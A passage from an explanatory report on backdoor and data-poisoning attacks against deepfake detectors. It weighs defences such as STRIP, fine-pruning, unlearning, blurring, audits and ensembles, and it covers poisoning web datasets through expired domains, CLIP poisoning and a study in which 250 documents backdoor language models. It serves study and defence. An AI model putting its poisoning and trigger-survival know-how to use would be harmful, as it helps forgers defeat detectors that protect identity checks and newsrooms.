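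The ratio has no obvious cut-off, because the two masks may differ in size even for a clean detector. Adding a suspicious blemish to a real face could take a much smaller patch than hiding forgery traces all over a fake, so a developer would need to know the usual ratio for clean detectors of the same design. The method also assumes that a small patch can imitate the trigger, which is reasonable for a white square but not for a faint pattern over the whole face or for a change that makes the person look younger.

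### Blending each image with others

STRIP, also from 2019, checks incoming images instead of the network. The operator blends the suspicious image with several clean ones and scores each blend. Blending should make the verdict on an ordinary image uncertain. If the image contains a strong trigger, the detector should keep giving the attacker's label. The operator measures uncertainty by the entropy, which for two labels is

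$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability of "real". Entropy is 1 when $p$ is 50% and approaches 0 as the detector becomes certain.

The invented detector from the earlier sections, whose log-odds are $2-4s+6t$, shows when this works. Suppose each blend is half the suspicious image and half a clean one.

| Suspicious image | Probability of "real", blended with a real face | Probability of "real", blended with a fake | Average entropy |
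| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary real face | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary fake | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| Fake, half the trigger survives | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Fake, a fifth of the trigger survives | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 |

A trigger that survives blending lowers the prediction entropy, which makes the poisoned image detectable, but a trigger that blending mostly destroys can raise the entropy above that of clean images. Han and colleagues found both patterns when they tested 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned images for each attack. Images poisoned with Blended and SIG, whose triggers cover the whole image, had clearly lower entropy than clean images. The entropy of images with natural triggers overlapped with that of clean images and was sometimes higher, probably because a smile loses its shape when another face shows through it.

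STRIP may also work poorly in forgery detection because a blend of two faces looks like a double exposure, and a detector might confidently call every such blend fake. Entropy would then be low for clean images too.

### Fine-tuning, pruning, distillation and unlearning

Liang and colleagues tried four repairs on their poisoned SBI detector, and Yuan and colleagues tried the same four on detectors poisoned with their passcode trigger.

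**Fine-tuning** is a short round of further training on trusted images, and both groups used 5% clean data. It relies on the fact that neural networks tend to lose behaviour that further training doesn't reinforce. In the invented detector, it would leave the trigger's weight unchanged, because clean images have $t=0$. A real network stores the trigger in weights it also uses for other purposes, so fine-tuning may disturb the backdoor by accident.

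**Fine-pruning**, from 2018, assumes that the neurons responsible for the backdoor are almost inactive on clean images. The developer removes the least active neurons, then fine-tunes the rest. Both research groups removed 99% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer. The detectors remained accurate, but the backdoor survived, so the remaining 1% must have been enough for both detection and the backdoor, which is plausible for a network with only two possible answers. Han and colleagues also pruned neurons gradually, and their natural triggers kept a high ASR. The neurons that respond to a broad smile probably also respond to ordinary mouths, so they would not look inactive on clean images.

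**Neural attention distillation (NAD)**, from 2021, uses two copies of the detector. The developer fine-tunes one copy, the "teacher", on clean data, then trains the other, the "student", to match the teacher's attention maps, which record where in the image its layers respond most strongly. NAD assumes that fine-tuning at least weakens the teacher's backdoor. Here it hardly did, and in Yuan and colleagues' clean-label test the fine-tuned detector had a higher attack success rate than the original, so a student trained to match it was unlikely to lose the backdoor.

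**Anti-backdoor learning (ABL)**, also from 2021, needs the suspect training data but no clean data. The developer picks out the images whose loss falls fastest early in training, assuming that most of them are poisoned. Later training raises the loss on those images, which weakens the link between trigger and label. A buyer who receives only a finished network cannot use ABL.

The table shows the results in per cent, except for the average score, which runs from 0 (real) to 100 (fake).

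| Repair | SBI: AUC | SBI: BD-AUC | SBI: average score of triggered fakes | Passcode, clean-label: accuracy | Passcode, clean-label: ASR | Passcode, dirty-label: ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92.06 | 84.52 | 15.97 | 97.45 | 96.62 | 100 |
| Fine-tuning | 92.07 | 83.23 | 14.46 | 98.76 | 98.68 | 99.19 |
| Fine-pruning | 91.74 | 85.28 | 11.96 | 97.78 | 88.99 | 99.84 |
| NAD | 92.02 | 86.05 | 15.24 | 97.32 | 94.49 | 100 |
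| ABL | 91.07 | 81.22 | 16.74 | 98.66 | 84.19 | 100 |

The average scores imply that, with a threshold of 50, at least 66% of triggered fakes still passed as real after every repair. ABL had the largest effect on both attacks, but the passcode trigger still worked on 84% of test images. If the test set was balanced, the detector's 98.66% accuracy means that at most about 3% of fakes passed without the trigger. The dirty-label figures probably count rejected genuine faces, as explained earlier, so they are less informative about fakes.

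ABL may have isolated the wrong images. Liang and colleagues isolated 1% of the data after poisoning 10% of the videos, so they could have caught at most about a tenth of the poisoned material. Yuan and colleagues isolated 10%, twice their stated poisoning rate, but their clean-label trigger makes marked faces harder to classify, so the loss on those faces may fall too slowly for ABL to select them. Neither group reports how many of the isolated images were poisoned. A few poisoned images can be enough for unlearning because they share a trigger, but only if clean images don't greatly outnumber them in the isolated set.

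Yuan and colleagues suggest that the repairs failed because they were designed for general image classification and because the passcode trigger has unusual properties. To separate these explanations, they would have had to repair the same detector after a simple attack such as BadNets. If the repairs removed the BadNets backdoor but not the passcode one, the trigger would be the more likely cause. Neither group reports such a comparison.

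All of these repair methods, like Neural Cleanse and STRIP, date from before 2022, so their failure is weak evidence of how newer methods would perform. A fair test would include newer repair methods, tune their settings on forgery data, and vary the amount of clean data, since 5% may be too little.

### Rotating, cropping, compressing and blurring

An operator who cannot remove the backdoor can try to destroy any trigger in incoming images. This doesn't require retraining the detector or knowing what the trigger looks like, but it may also destroy the forgery traces that the detector needs.

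Han and colleagues rotated test images by 10 degrees. The next table gives the results before and after rotation, in per cent. The last column is the share of the attacker's untriggered fakes that the detector missed.

| Trigger | ASR | Benign accuracy | Untriggered fakes missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 99.80 → 11.00 | 99.98 → 98.58 | 0.0 → 1.8 |
| WaNet | 98.40 → 62.70 | 99.89 → 99.24 | 1.9 → 0.2 |
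| Rough skin | 97.10 → 98.40 | 99.99 → 99.54 | 0.8 → 5.0 |
| Broad smile | 97.70 → 98.50 | 99.91 → 99.85 | 0.6 → 1.9 |
| Broad smile and young face | 99.30 → 98.70 | 99.84 → 99.54 | 0.3 → 2.7 |

Rotation moved most of the BadNets patch out of the frame, but it did not remove the smile trigger. Rotation also caused four of the five detectors to pass more untriggered fakes. With the rough-skin trigger, the ASR rose slightly and the detector missed about six times as many untriggered fakes.

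They tried more transformations on detectors trained partly on Stable Diffusion portraits. The last column gives the range of benign accuracy across four poisoned detectors, including one whose trigger is a smile combined with a young face.

| Transformation | BadNets ASR | WaNet ASR | Smile ASR | Benign accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100.0 | 97.09 | 96.53 | 99.83–99.98 |
| Rotation by 15 degrees | 3.43 | 19.23 | 91.80 | 94.46–99.04 |
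| JPEG compression | 100.0 | 83.78 | 96.64 | 99.65–99.88 |
| Cropping to the centre | 0.0 | 98.13 | 96.42 | 99.77–99.99 |
| Shrinking by 10% and enlarging again | 100.0 | 45.32 | 95.69 | 99.77–99.88 |

Cropping removed the corner patch completely with almost no loss of accuracy. It did nothing against WaNet, which was most sensitive to rotation and resizing. No transformation brought the smile trigger's attack success rate below 91%. The larger rotation reduced the smile detector's accuracy by more than four percentage points, or about 500 extra errors on 12,000 test images. These losses may be underestimates, because the test fakes came from the same generators as the training fakes, and a detector has less margin on unfamiliar forgeries.

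For SBI, compression weakened Liang and colleagues' trigger only slightly more than it reduced detection on ordinary faces. At JPEG quality 50, the trigger's BD-AUC fell from 84.52% to 78.41%, and the poisoned detector's AUC on ordinary faces fell from 92.06% to 86.50%. A clean SBI detector's AUC fell by about as much. The BD-AUC of the older Blended trigger fell further, from 68.13% to 56.96%. Modest random changes in brightness and contrast reduced accuracy only slightly and had little effect on Liang and colleagues' trigger, whose BD-AUC stayed at about 83% or higher.

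The passcode trigger has a clearer weakness, Gaussian blur. Yuan and colleagues applied blur, noise, compression and cropping to 512 × 512 pixel faces and scored them with F3Net, a detector that looks for forgery traces in an image's frequencies. The trigger survived noise, compression and cropping well, but its success rate fell quickly as the blur increased, and at a radius of 11 it had almost no effect. Yuan and colleagues think the averaging in a blur breaks up the pattern, while the other operations leave its overall structure intact.

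Yuan and colleagues don't report F3Net's accuracy on ordinary blurred faces, so the value of blurring as a defence is unknown. If strong blur made every face look fake to F3Net, the clean-label ASR would also fall to almost zero, but the detector would be useless. The compression results for SBI, together with Xception's lower accuracy on heavily compressed video, suggest that losing fine detail harms detection. Yuan and colleagues also consider heavy blurring unlikely in practice because it visibly damages the picture. An operator could avoid this damage by blurring only the copy that the detector scores.

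A less demanding way to use these transformations is to score each image before and after the change. If a face passes as real but looks fake after a slight crop or blur, the operator can send it to a human reviewer. Ordinary images near the threshold would also change verdicts, so the operator would first have to measure how often this happens on trusted faces. A smile used as a trigger would usually pass this check too, because it survives the transformations.

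### Auditing a purchased model

A buyer can also compare a suspect model with models known to be clean. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) proposes this as a way for a consumer protection authority to check companies that train models for customers. An inspector poses as a customer and orders a model, specifying the training data and method. The inspector also trains 14 clean and 14 poisoned models with the same method.

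The inspector runs a set of test images through the ordered model and each clean reference model, then measures how much their outputs differ. The median difference is the ordered model's score, and a high score suggests a backdoor. The reference models show where to put the threshold. Berta and colleagues rate the results by

$$J=\text{share of poisoned models caught}+\text{share of clean models cleared}-1$$

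so a perfect test has $J=1$ and random guessing has $J=0$.

Their backdoors are semantic, but cruder than one triggered by a smile. Each involves giving a group of unrelated images one label, such as labelling pictures of fruit "horse". On two sets of everyday photographs, their best settings reached $J=1.00$. K-Arm, a successor to Neural Cleanse that also searches for small triggers, reached at most 0.36 and mostly scored zero or less. This supports the view that Neural Cleanse is the wrong kind of test for natural triggers.

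The result for faces was weaker. On models that recognised 100 people, the best choice of test images gave $J=0.71$, equivalent to 24 correct decisions out of 28. Images generated to expose hidden backdoors gave only 0.07, although they did best when the company tried to avoid detection.

Applying the audit to forgery detectors would be even harder. The most reliable comparison uses the angle between two models' output vectors, which carries little information when a detector has only two outputs. The inspector must also know the training data, so the audit can't be used on a commercial detector trained on a private collection. Berta and colleagues estimate that an audit takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one model, although the inspector can reuse the reference models.

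The audit can expose a company that adds a backdoor to clean data, but Yuan and colleagues' attacker supplies the dataset. If the supplier has already poisoned the data, the inspector's "clean" models will learn the same backdoor, and the suspect model will look normal beside them.

### Testing models that answer in sentences

Vision-language models need a different test because they answer in words. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluProbe*, start from the observation that a model trained to say "dog" when it sees a trigger also becomes slightly too ready to say "dog" in general. Clear images normally hide this tendency. To bring it out, they add heavy noise to a clean image and choose each next word by the score

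$$2\,\ell(\text{word}\mid\text{noisy image})-\ell(\text{word}\mid\text{original image})$$

where $\ell$ here is the model's raw score for a word, not a loss. The formula favours words that the model prefers when it can hardly see the picture. Guo and colleagues collect the words that appear in this description but not in one designed to suppress such errors. They repeat this for 100 images. If the most common word is at least 2.3 percentage points more frequent than the next one, they classify the model as backdoored.

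HalluProbe was between 87.5% and 97.9% accurate across three models and six attacks. Each test used 24 poisoned and 24 clean versions of a model. Guo and colleagues also adapted two older methods, STRIP and Neural Cleanse, to these models. Both were about 90% accurate against a BadNets patch but only 48% to 56% accurate against a trigger that changes the colours of the whole image.

HalluProbe compares text descriptions, which a forgery detector that gives only a score doesn't produce. A vision-language model that answers only "real" or "fake" would give it very little text. In one test, limiting descriptions to 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) cut HalluProbe's accuracy from 95.83% to 75%, and it missed half of the poisoned models. It is better suited to a model that explains in several sentences why a face looks forged. Its main tests did not include clean-label attacks.

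### A backdoor that retraining almost removed

Repair has worked much better on at least one speech model. Help Net Security's *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* describes an Imperial College London study in which researchers fine-tuned Whisper, a speech-to-text model, to insert a chosen phrase when it heard a particular person's voice and to transcribe most other people normally. They used two minutes of real speech and 18 minutes of cloned speech for each of five well-known targets. The attack worked about nine times in ten for the best target and between half and two-thirds of the time for the others.

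Retraining Whisper on ordinary clean audio almost eliminated the backdoor, even when the audio included no recordings of the target. Similar retraining had almost no effect on the backdoors studied by Liang and colleagues and by Yuan and colleagues. Several differences between the experiments could explain the contrasting results.

- **When the attacker added the backdoor.** Whisper had already learned to transcribe speech before the attacker fine-tuned it. The forgery detectors learned the trigger and the detection task together, so the two may be harder to separate.
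- **How much the backdoor interfered with normal use.** On one standard test, the poisoned Whisper made nearly twice as many transcription errors as the original. Clean retraining would correct those errors and could weaken the backdoor along with them. The detectors' backdoors cost almost no accuracy, so clean images put little pressure on them.
- **How much clean data resembled the trigger.** Other people's voices share some features with the target's voice, but ordinary faces contain no passcode pattern.

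The last difference would matter in the invented detector if ordinary images had a trigger value of $t=0.2$ instead of 0. With the weight at 6, each clean fake would pull the weight down about eight times as hard as each clean real face pushed it up, so fine-tuning would weaken the backdoor even if the developer didn't know the trigger. A smile backdoor might therefore be easier to repair than a pixel pattern, as long as the clean data included enough correctly labelled smiling fakes. Han and colleagues tested pruning but not ordinary fine-tuning, so this remains a guess.

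These explanations don't amount to a general rule. In the same speech study, the audio model Qwen kept a good part of its backdoor after clean retraining. A direct test would be to plant the same trigger in two copies of a forgery detector, one during its original training and the other during a short later round, and then give both the same clean retraining.

The speech study also suggests that attackers can adapt to input transformations. Software that disguised the speaker's voice stopped the attack at first, but the backdoor mostly worked again once the attacker trained on disguised voices. An attacker who expects a detector's operator to blur or rotate images could likewise add blurred or rotated triggers to the training data.

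### Several detectors or one repaired detector

An operator can also buy or train several detectors and combine their outputs instead of repairing one. As with models trained on separate suppliers' data, this helps only if the detectors don't share poisoned data or poisoned pretrained weights.

Suppose that an operator has three detectors and one contains a backdoor that always works. The other two miss a share $m$ of fakes, and their mistakes are independent. Under majority voting, a triggered fake passes if either clean detector misses it:

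$$P(\text{pass})=1-(1-m)^2$$

If the operator flags an image whenever any detector classifies it as fake, a triggered fake passes only if both clean detectors miss it, which happens with probability $m^2$.

| Fakes missed by each clean detector | Triggered fakes that pass a majority vote | Triggered fakes that pass if one flag is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 9.8% | 0.25% |
| 20% | 36% | 4% |
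| 50% | 75% | 25% |

After the most effective repair in Yuan and colleagues' clean-label test, 84% of triggered fakes still passed. If three detectors make errors independently and one is backdoored, a majority vote lets fewer triggered fakes through unless each clean detector misses more than 60% of fakes. Flagging an image when any one detector classifies it as fake is safer against a backdoor but produces more false alarms. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of real faces, this rule flags about 3% of them, while a majority vote flags about 0.03%.

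Real detectors often make the same mistakes, so these figures are optimistic. A vote among detectors like Cao and Gong's would usually fail on fakes from an unfamiliar program, with or without a trigger. The members must also be able to detect the same kinds of forgery. SBI pairs well with an Xception detector on face swaps, but not on StyleGAN portraits. If the backdoored detector was the only one trained on synthetic faces, the others could not reliably outvote it. A trigger such as Bad-Deepfake's, designed to fool clean detectors, might also affect several members at once.

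An ensemble takes more computation to run than one detector, but the operator needs only the detectors' outputs, not their weights or any clean training data. If one detector repeatedly labels images real when the other two classify them as fake with high confidence, the operator can also collect those images and look for a feature they share.

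## Whether detectors in use are exposed

The experiments show that a backdoor can work in the laboratory. For it to threaten a detector in use, five more conditions must hold. The attacker must be able to get images into the training data and to supply enough of them. The trigger must survive any changes made to the fake before it reaches the detector. Poisoning must be worth the effort even though easier methods exist. Finally, what happens to the fake must depend on the detector's verdict.

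A search of preprints found no documented case of a poisoned forgery detector in use and no poisoning test on a commercial detector. The search did not cover news reports or incident databases. The lack of cases is weak evidence of safety, because a working backdoor leaves a detector's results on ordinary inputs unchanged, and a company that found one would have little reason to announce it.

### The attacker can get images into the training data

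Some image datasets are supplied as a list of web addresses with labels, and each developer downloads the pictures from the original sites. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an outsider can buy a listed site's expired domain name and put different pictures at the listed addresses. Everyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the attacker's pictures instead of the ones the supplier saw.

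They measured how much of ten datasets an attacker could take over in this way. Three are collections of faces. The last column is calculated from their percentages and rounded dataset sizes.

| Dataset | Images | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 | Approximate number of images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PubFig | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | 190 |
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | 610 |
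| VGG Face | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | 4,400 |

Carlini and colleagues tested whether anyone still downloaded such old datasets by buying six expired domains listed in each one and logging the requests for a year, without serving any pictures. VGG Face had at least three apparent downloads a month and FaceScrub at least seven. FaceScrub and PubFig come with file hashes that would reveal a swapped picture, but almost no third-party download programs check them.

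An attacker who buys domains cannot change the labels or add addresses to the list, but a clean-label attack requires neither. The three collections label each face with a person's name, and a developer who used them as a source of genuine faces would label every picture "real".

Buying domains doesn't work against a dataset that the supplier distributes as finished files. The attacker would have to poison the material before release or become the supplier. Sun and colleagues assume the latter for Bad-Deepfake, where the attacker publishes a poisoned dataset and waits for others to train on it. The dataset must be good enough for strangers to want it. Neither buying domains nor publishing a poisoned dataset works against a company that films its own faces for training.

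Such a company may still start from someone else's pretrained encoder. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) lists several ways poison can enter CLIP, including images scraped from the web, outside training services, and shared copies that other people have retrained.

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) tested whether an attacker could plant a backdoor through web images. They put a small patch on about 300 of 3 million captioned pictures, gave those 300 captions describing an object of the attacker's choice, and trained their own copies of CLIP on the full set. When these models classified new images by comparing them with captions, they gave the attacker's label to about half of those with the patch. The encoder also represented patched images as similar, whatever they showed, with a typical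 similarity of 0.78 compared with about 0.1 for ordinary pairs.

If an encoder produces similar features for all triggered faces, a detector built on it will tend to classify them all the same way. But the attacker doesn't control whether that classification is real or fake, because the developer trains the final classifier later on other data. Carlini and Terzis also found that the backdoor could work when CLIP was used to compare images with captions but fail when they trained a simple classifier on CLIP's features, which is closer to how a forgery detector uses it. Images posted to the web after an encoder is trained cannot affect it, so the attacker would have to tamper with a copy or wait for the next version.

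In 2021, Carlini and Terzis knew of no security-critical use of such encoders. Developers now build forgery detectors on them, but none of the main attack studies tested such a detector.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison a dataset. In one collection for which they had the original images, only one domain had changed both owner and images, and its new owner was using it to show advertisements. They found nothing malicious in a sample of several thousand domains from the much larger LAION-400M. Six of the ten datasets have since adopted the integrity checks they recommended. An outsider could have poisoned some face collections cheaply, but there is no evidence that anyone did.

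### The attacker can supply enough images

The main attacks on forgery detectors poisoned roughly 3% to 10% of the data. An attacker who needed 5% of a million faces would have to supply 50,000, so the difficulty of poisoning a large dataset depends heavily on whether a backdoor requires a fixed percentage or a fixed number of poisoned faces.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A successful backdoor made the model write gibberish whenever it read the phrase.

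At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. A hundredfold increase in harmless training examples made little difference to the attack's success.

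The invented detector from the earlier sections shows why a number can matter more than a percentage. Training software usually adjusts the weights after each small batch of images. During one pass through the dataset, the poisoned images change the trigger's weight by about

$$\Delta w\approx\frac{\eta}{B}\,n_p\,(1-p)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of each adjustment, $B$ is the number of images in a batch, $n_p$ is the number of poisoned images, and $1-p$ is the push from each one. The size of the dataset does not appear in the formula. Clean images have $t=0$, so adding a million of them would leave $w$ unchanged.

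There are several reasons why the result for language models may not carry over to forgery detectors.

- **Each poisoned document contained the output that the attacker wanted.** It therefore worked like a falsely labelled image. A clean-label trigger must compete with the ordinary features of the target class, as Yang and colleagues put it, and so usually needs more images.
- **Clean images may contain the trigger.** A made-up phrase hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, but people in ordinary photographs do smile. A dataset ten times as large would contain ten times as many correctly labelled smiling fakes. In the earlier smile example, that cuts a smiling fake's chance of passing from 85% to 36% if the number of poisoned images stays the same.
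- **More clean data also means more training steps.** Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a trigger's weight can fade between one poisoned image and the next. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors.

Writing gibberish is also a very simple behaviour. Anthropic says in its summary of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

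Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP on datasets of 50,000 to 3 million images and found that a fixed number of poisoned images was enough at every size only if that number was above some minimum. The attack worked equally well at every size with 300 poisoned images, but with 75 it weakened once the dataset grew beyond a million.

One result in *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) has little bearing on forgery detectors, because the attacker in that study wanted to be able to produce any of the labels, while a forger needs only the label "real". With 12,000 poisoned images, a standard attack's success rate fell from 99.98% on a dataset with 2,000 classes to 0.03% on one with 4,000, but those images amounted to six per class in the smaller dataset and only three in the larger one.

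The percentage of training data that is poisoned doesn't reliably predict whether an attack will succeed. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) kept the poisoning rate at 1% while changing the size of the dataset, and found no consistent trend in the success of targeted attacks.

Backdoor attacks on small datasets have succeeded with few poisoned images. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023), poisoning 50 carefully chosen images out of the 50,000 in CIFAR-10 gave an attack success rate of 91.8%, although three standard defences cut it to between 19% and 27%. *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023) reached 95.4% on face recognition by poisoning 30 of PubFig's 4,921 training images. Yang and colleagues' checkerboard needed even fewer poisoned images.

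Backdooring a forgery detector may therefore take far fewer poisoned images than the published attacks used. The researchers chose their poisoning rates and did not claim that they were the minimum. A direct test would keep the number of poisoned faces fixed while increasing the number of clean ones. The main forgery studies don't report such a test.

Access to the training data may limit an attacker more than the number of poisoned samples needed. Anthropic points out that this has always been the case, since someone who can insert one poisoned web page can make it longer. Adding more poison is harder with images, because a person who buys an expired domain can replace only the pictures that the dataset already lists there.

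### The trigger survives processing

A trigger has to survive two rounds of processing. Before training, the developer's software crops, shrinks and perhaps compresses each poisoned photograph. Once the detector is in use, a platform re-encodes the finished fake, and the operator's software selects frames, finds the face and resizes it.

In the tests described earlier, moderate compression weakened the pixel triggers only a little, strong blur disabled the passcode trigger, and the smile trigger still worked after every change tested. Those tests mostly applied one change at a time to still images. A video posted to a social network goes through several changes in a row, so the tests probably overstate how well faint patterns survive.

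The patch's position also matters, because a face finder rarely crops two pictures the same way. When Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP with the patch always in the same corner, the backdoor worked less well with the patch elsewhere in the image. Placing the patch at random in training produced a much stronger backdoor that worked equally well wherever the patch appeared, but only with more than about 300 poisoned images. With 75, the encoder barely learned the backdoor. An attacker who wants a more robust trigger may therefore have to supply more images.

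For video, the outcome also depends on how the operator combines the frames' scores. Suppose a detector with a threshold of 0.5 gives a fake's frames a score of 0.9 when the trigger has been lost and 0.1 when it has survived. If the operator averages the scores, as SBI's developers do, the fake passes when the trigger survives in more than half of the frames. If the operator uses the highest score, a single frame without the trigger exposes the fake, but genuine videos would also cause more false alarms.

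Attackers can get around some of these obstacles. A forger can post a marked video, download it again and see how much of the pattern is left, although this doesn't show what the operator's software does afterwards. Resizing can also help the attacker. Each of OmClic's poisoned photographs looks like one person at full size and like another when software shrinks it, so the label looks correct to anyone who inspects the original.

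*Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) attacks face recognition using physical objects in front of the camera as triggers, which avoids digital editing at test time. The trigger isn't visible in the poisoned training images. A fraudster on a live video call could try using a physical trigger against a forgery detector, provided the face-swapping software left the object in the picture.

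### A backdoor is worth the effort

Most forgers have easier options than poisoning a detector's training data. *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (2026) assumes an attacker who uses the best available generators and known adversarial techniques but does not touch the training data. According to *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), detectors often perform worse on images from unfamiliar generators and under adversarial manipulation. A backdoor would help a forger little if the detector already misses most fakes from unfamiliar generators, as Cao and Gong's did.

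How much a backdoor gains depends on how many fakes the forger wants to pass and how good the detector is. If $k$ is the number of fakes, $r$ the probability that the poisoned images end up in the detector that the forger later faces, $a$ the attack success rate and $q$ the share of fakes that would pass anyway, the expected number of additional fakes that pass is

$$k\,r\,(a-q)$$

The following cases are invented and assume that $r$ is 5% and $a$ is 95%.

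| Forger | Fakes | Share that would pass anyway | Additional fakes that pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual, weak detector | 10 | 80% | 0.075 |
| Individual, good detector | 10 | 5% | 0.45 |
| Organised group, good detector | 10,000 | 5% | 450 |

An individual forger gains almost nothing from poisoning. It makes more sense for a group that expects to send many fakes past a good detector, or for a supplier who sells triggers to many forgers, as Yuan and colleagues imagine. For a supplier, $r$ is also much higher, because every developer who uses the dataset trains on the poisoned images.

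A backdoor also helps an attacker evade detection for longer than an unfamiliar generator does. When developers notice that a new program's fakes are getting through, they can add examples to the training set. Those examples contain no trigger, so training on them does little to remove a backdoor, and retraining on the same poisoned faces plants it again. The attacker has to be patient, though, because poisoning comes before training and nobody tells the attacker whether it worked.

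Fraudsters already use deepfakes against identity checks without backdoors. Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification* (2026) describes an arrest in the Spanish region of Murcia. Police accuse a man of posing as 30 people in 38 attempts to obtain digital signature certificates through live video identification. He allegedly fed a real-time face swap into the video stream and used special lighting to imitate the security features of identity documents. A momentary lag in the video exposed him by showing his own face.

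### The detector's verdict decides the outcome

A backdoor in the forgery detector would not have hidden that lag. Identity checks often combine several tests, and a trigger in the image affects only the test that was trained to respond to it.

Chris Allgrove of the testing laboratory Ingenium Biometrics said at a 2026 industry conference that attackers can insert false video in the camera feed, inside the app or device, or between the app and the remote system that makes the decision (Biometric Update, *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes*, 2026). Injection-attack detection looks for signs of this, such as a virtual camera, and may not depend on the content of the picture.

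Stephanie Schuckers, who spoke at the same session, described another check, in which the screen shows random shapes and the software looks for their reflections in the user's eyes. A deepfake would have to reproduce the right shapes in the right order in real time, which a trigger chosen before training cannot do.

Additional checks reduce the damage from a backdoor but don't eliminate it. If a forgery detector misses 5% of fakes without the trigger and 95% with it, and an independent injection check misses 10% of fakes either way, then the share that passes both is 0.5% without the trigger and 9.5% with it. The trigger still makes a fake 19 times as likely to get through. There may also be gaps between the checks, since according to Allgrove, vendors disagree about which parts of the process they are responsible for.

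Outside identity checks, a detector may be the only safeguard. *VendorBench-100* (2026), which compares 36 systems on 100 difficult images, notes that commercial services let an organisation submit an image and receive a verdict without running its own model. It adds that independent testers rarely verify the accuracy figures these services advertise. A small newsroom or website that relies on one service has no other protection if the service's detector has a backdoor.

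*SynthForensics* (2026) recommends treating a detector's output as one signal among several, because a detector that mistakenly flags real footage as fake can harm a journalist or witness. The same advice would protect people against a backdoor that makes a detector flag real footage.

### Liveness checks, speech and generated images

Researchers have also attacked liveness checks directly. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* reports tests on two detectors, STDN and PatchNet, using two collections of live and spoofed face videos, SiW and OULU-NPU. The attacker hides features of one chosen face in some of the live training images. The attack success rate (ASR) is how often the detector then accepts a spoof of that face as live. The table shows results for the study's own attack, in per cent.

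| Detector and dataset | Live images replaced | Average error rate before → after | ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STDN, SiW | 50 | 12.68 → 19.06 | 100.00 |
| PatchNet, SiW | 60 | 2.56 → 1.98 | 100.00 |
| PatchNet, OULU-NPU | 80 | 8.37 → 8.00 | 43.33 |

Hardly anyone except the dataset's supplier could replace half of its live images, though the study calls the attack a realistic threat. In the STDN test, the error rate rose by more than six percentage points, which a developer might well notice, although the study says it barely changes. The STDN result comes from a detector trained on printed photographs and tested on spoofs shown on screens. As with face forgeries, an unfamiliar kind of attack may be easier to get past the detector even without a backdoor.

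For voice systems, *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes two attacks whose triggers are changes to the voice itself, more like a smile in a face image than an added patch. One uses an emotional tone of voice and had an attack success rate of up to 98.9% with 5% to 10% of the data poisoned. The other changes the speaker's voice with conversion software and reached 99.94% with 1% poisoned. The search of preprints found no backdoor experiments on detectors of synthetic speech or on general detectors of generated images.

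Any learned detector should have the same weakness if outsiders can alter examples of its harmless class. The attacker adds a rare feature to harmless examples before training and to harmful ones afterwards, and every label stays correct. This works only if the harmful item still serves its purpose with the feature added, the detector can learn the feature, and few correctly labelled harmful examples already have it. Harmless material is often the easier class to poison because developers collect it from the public in large amounts. Detectors trained on harmful examples made from harmless ones, such as SBI and Face X-ray, have some protection.

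### Legal duties and certification

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The article also covers adversarial examples and tampering with pretrained components, which would include a backdoored encoder. It doesn't specify a test or an acceptable attack success rate.

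The Act has no category for deepfake detectors, so whether Article 15 covers one depends on its use. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, includes systems that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence. This probably covers a detector that checks whether a recording is genuine. The entry on remote biometric identification excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, so the annex probably does not cover a detector in a bank's identity check. The annex also does not list the moderation of online posts.

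The EU has postponed the duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

Suppliers of identity checks also face technical standards. NIST's digital identity guidelines call for independent evaluation of biometric systems. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies such systems, has aligned version 5.0 of its requirements with those guidelines. Biometric Update reports that the new version requires more test subjects at one certification level and lower rates of false acceptance and false rejection. These changes make the measured error rates more reliable, but a backdoored system could still pass, because the test subjects would be unlikely to show the trigger.
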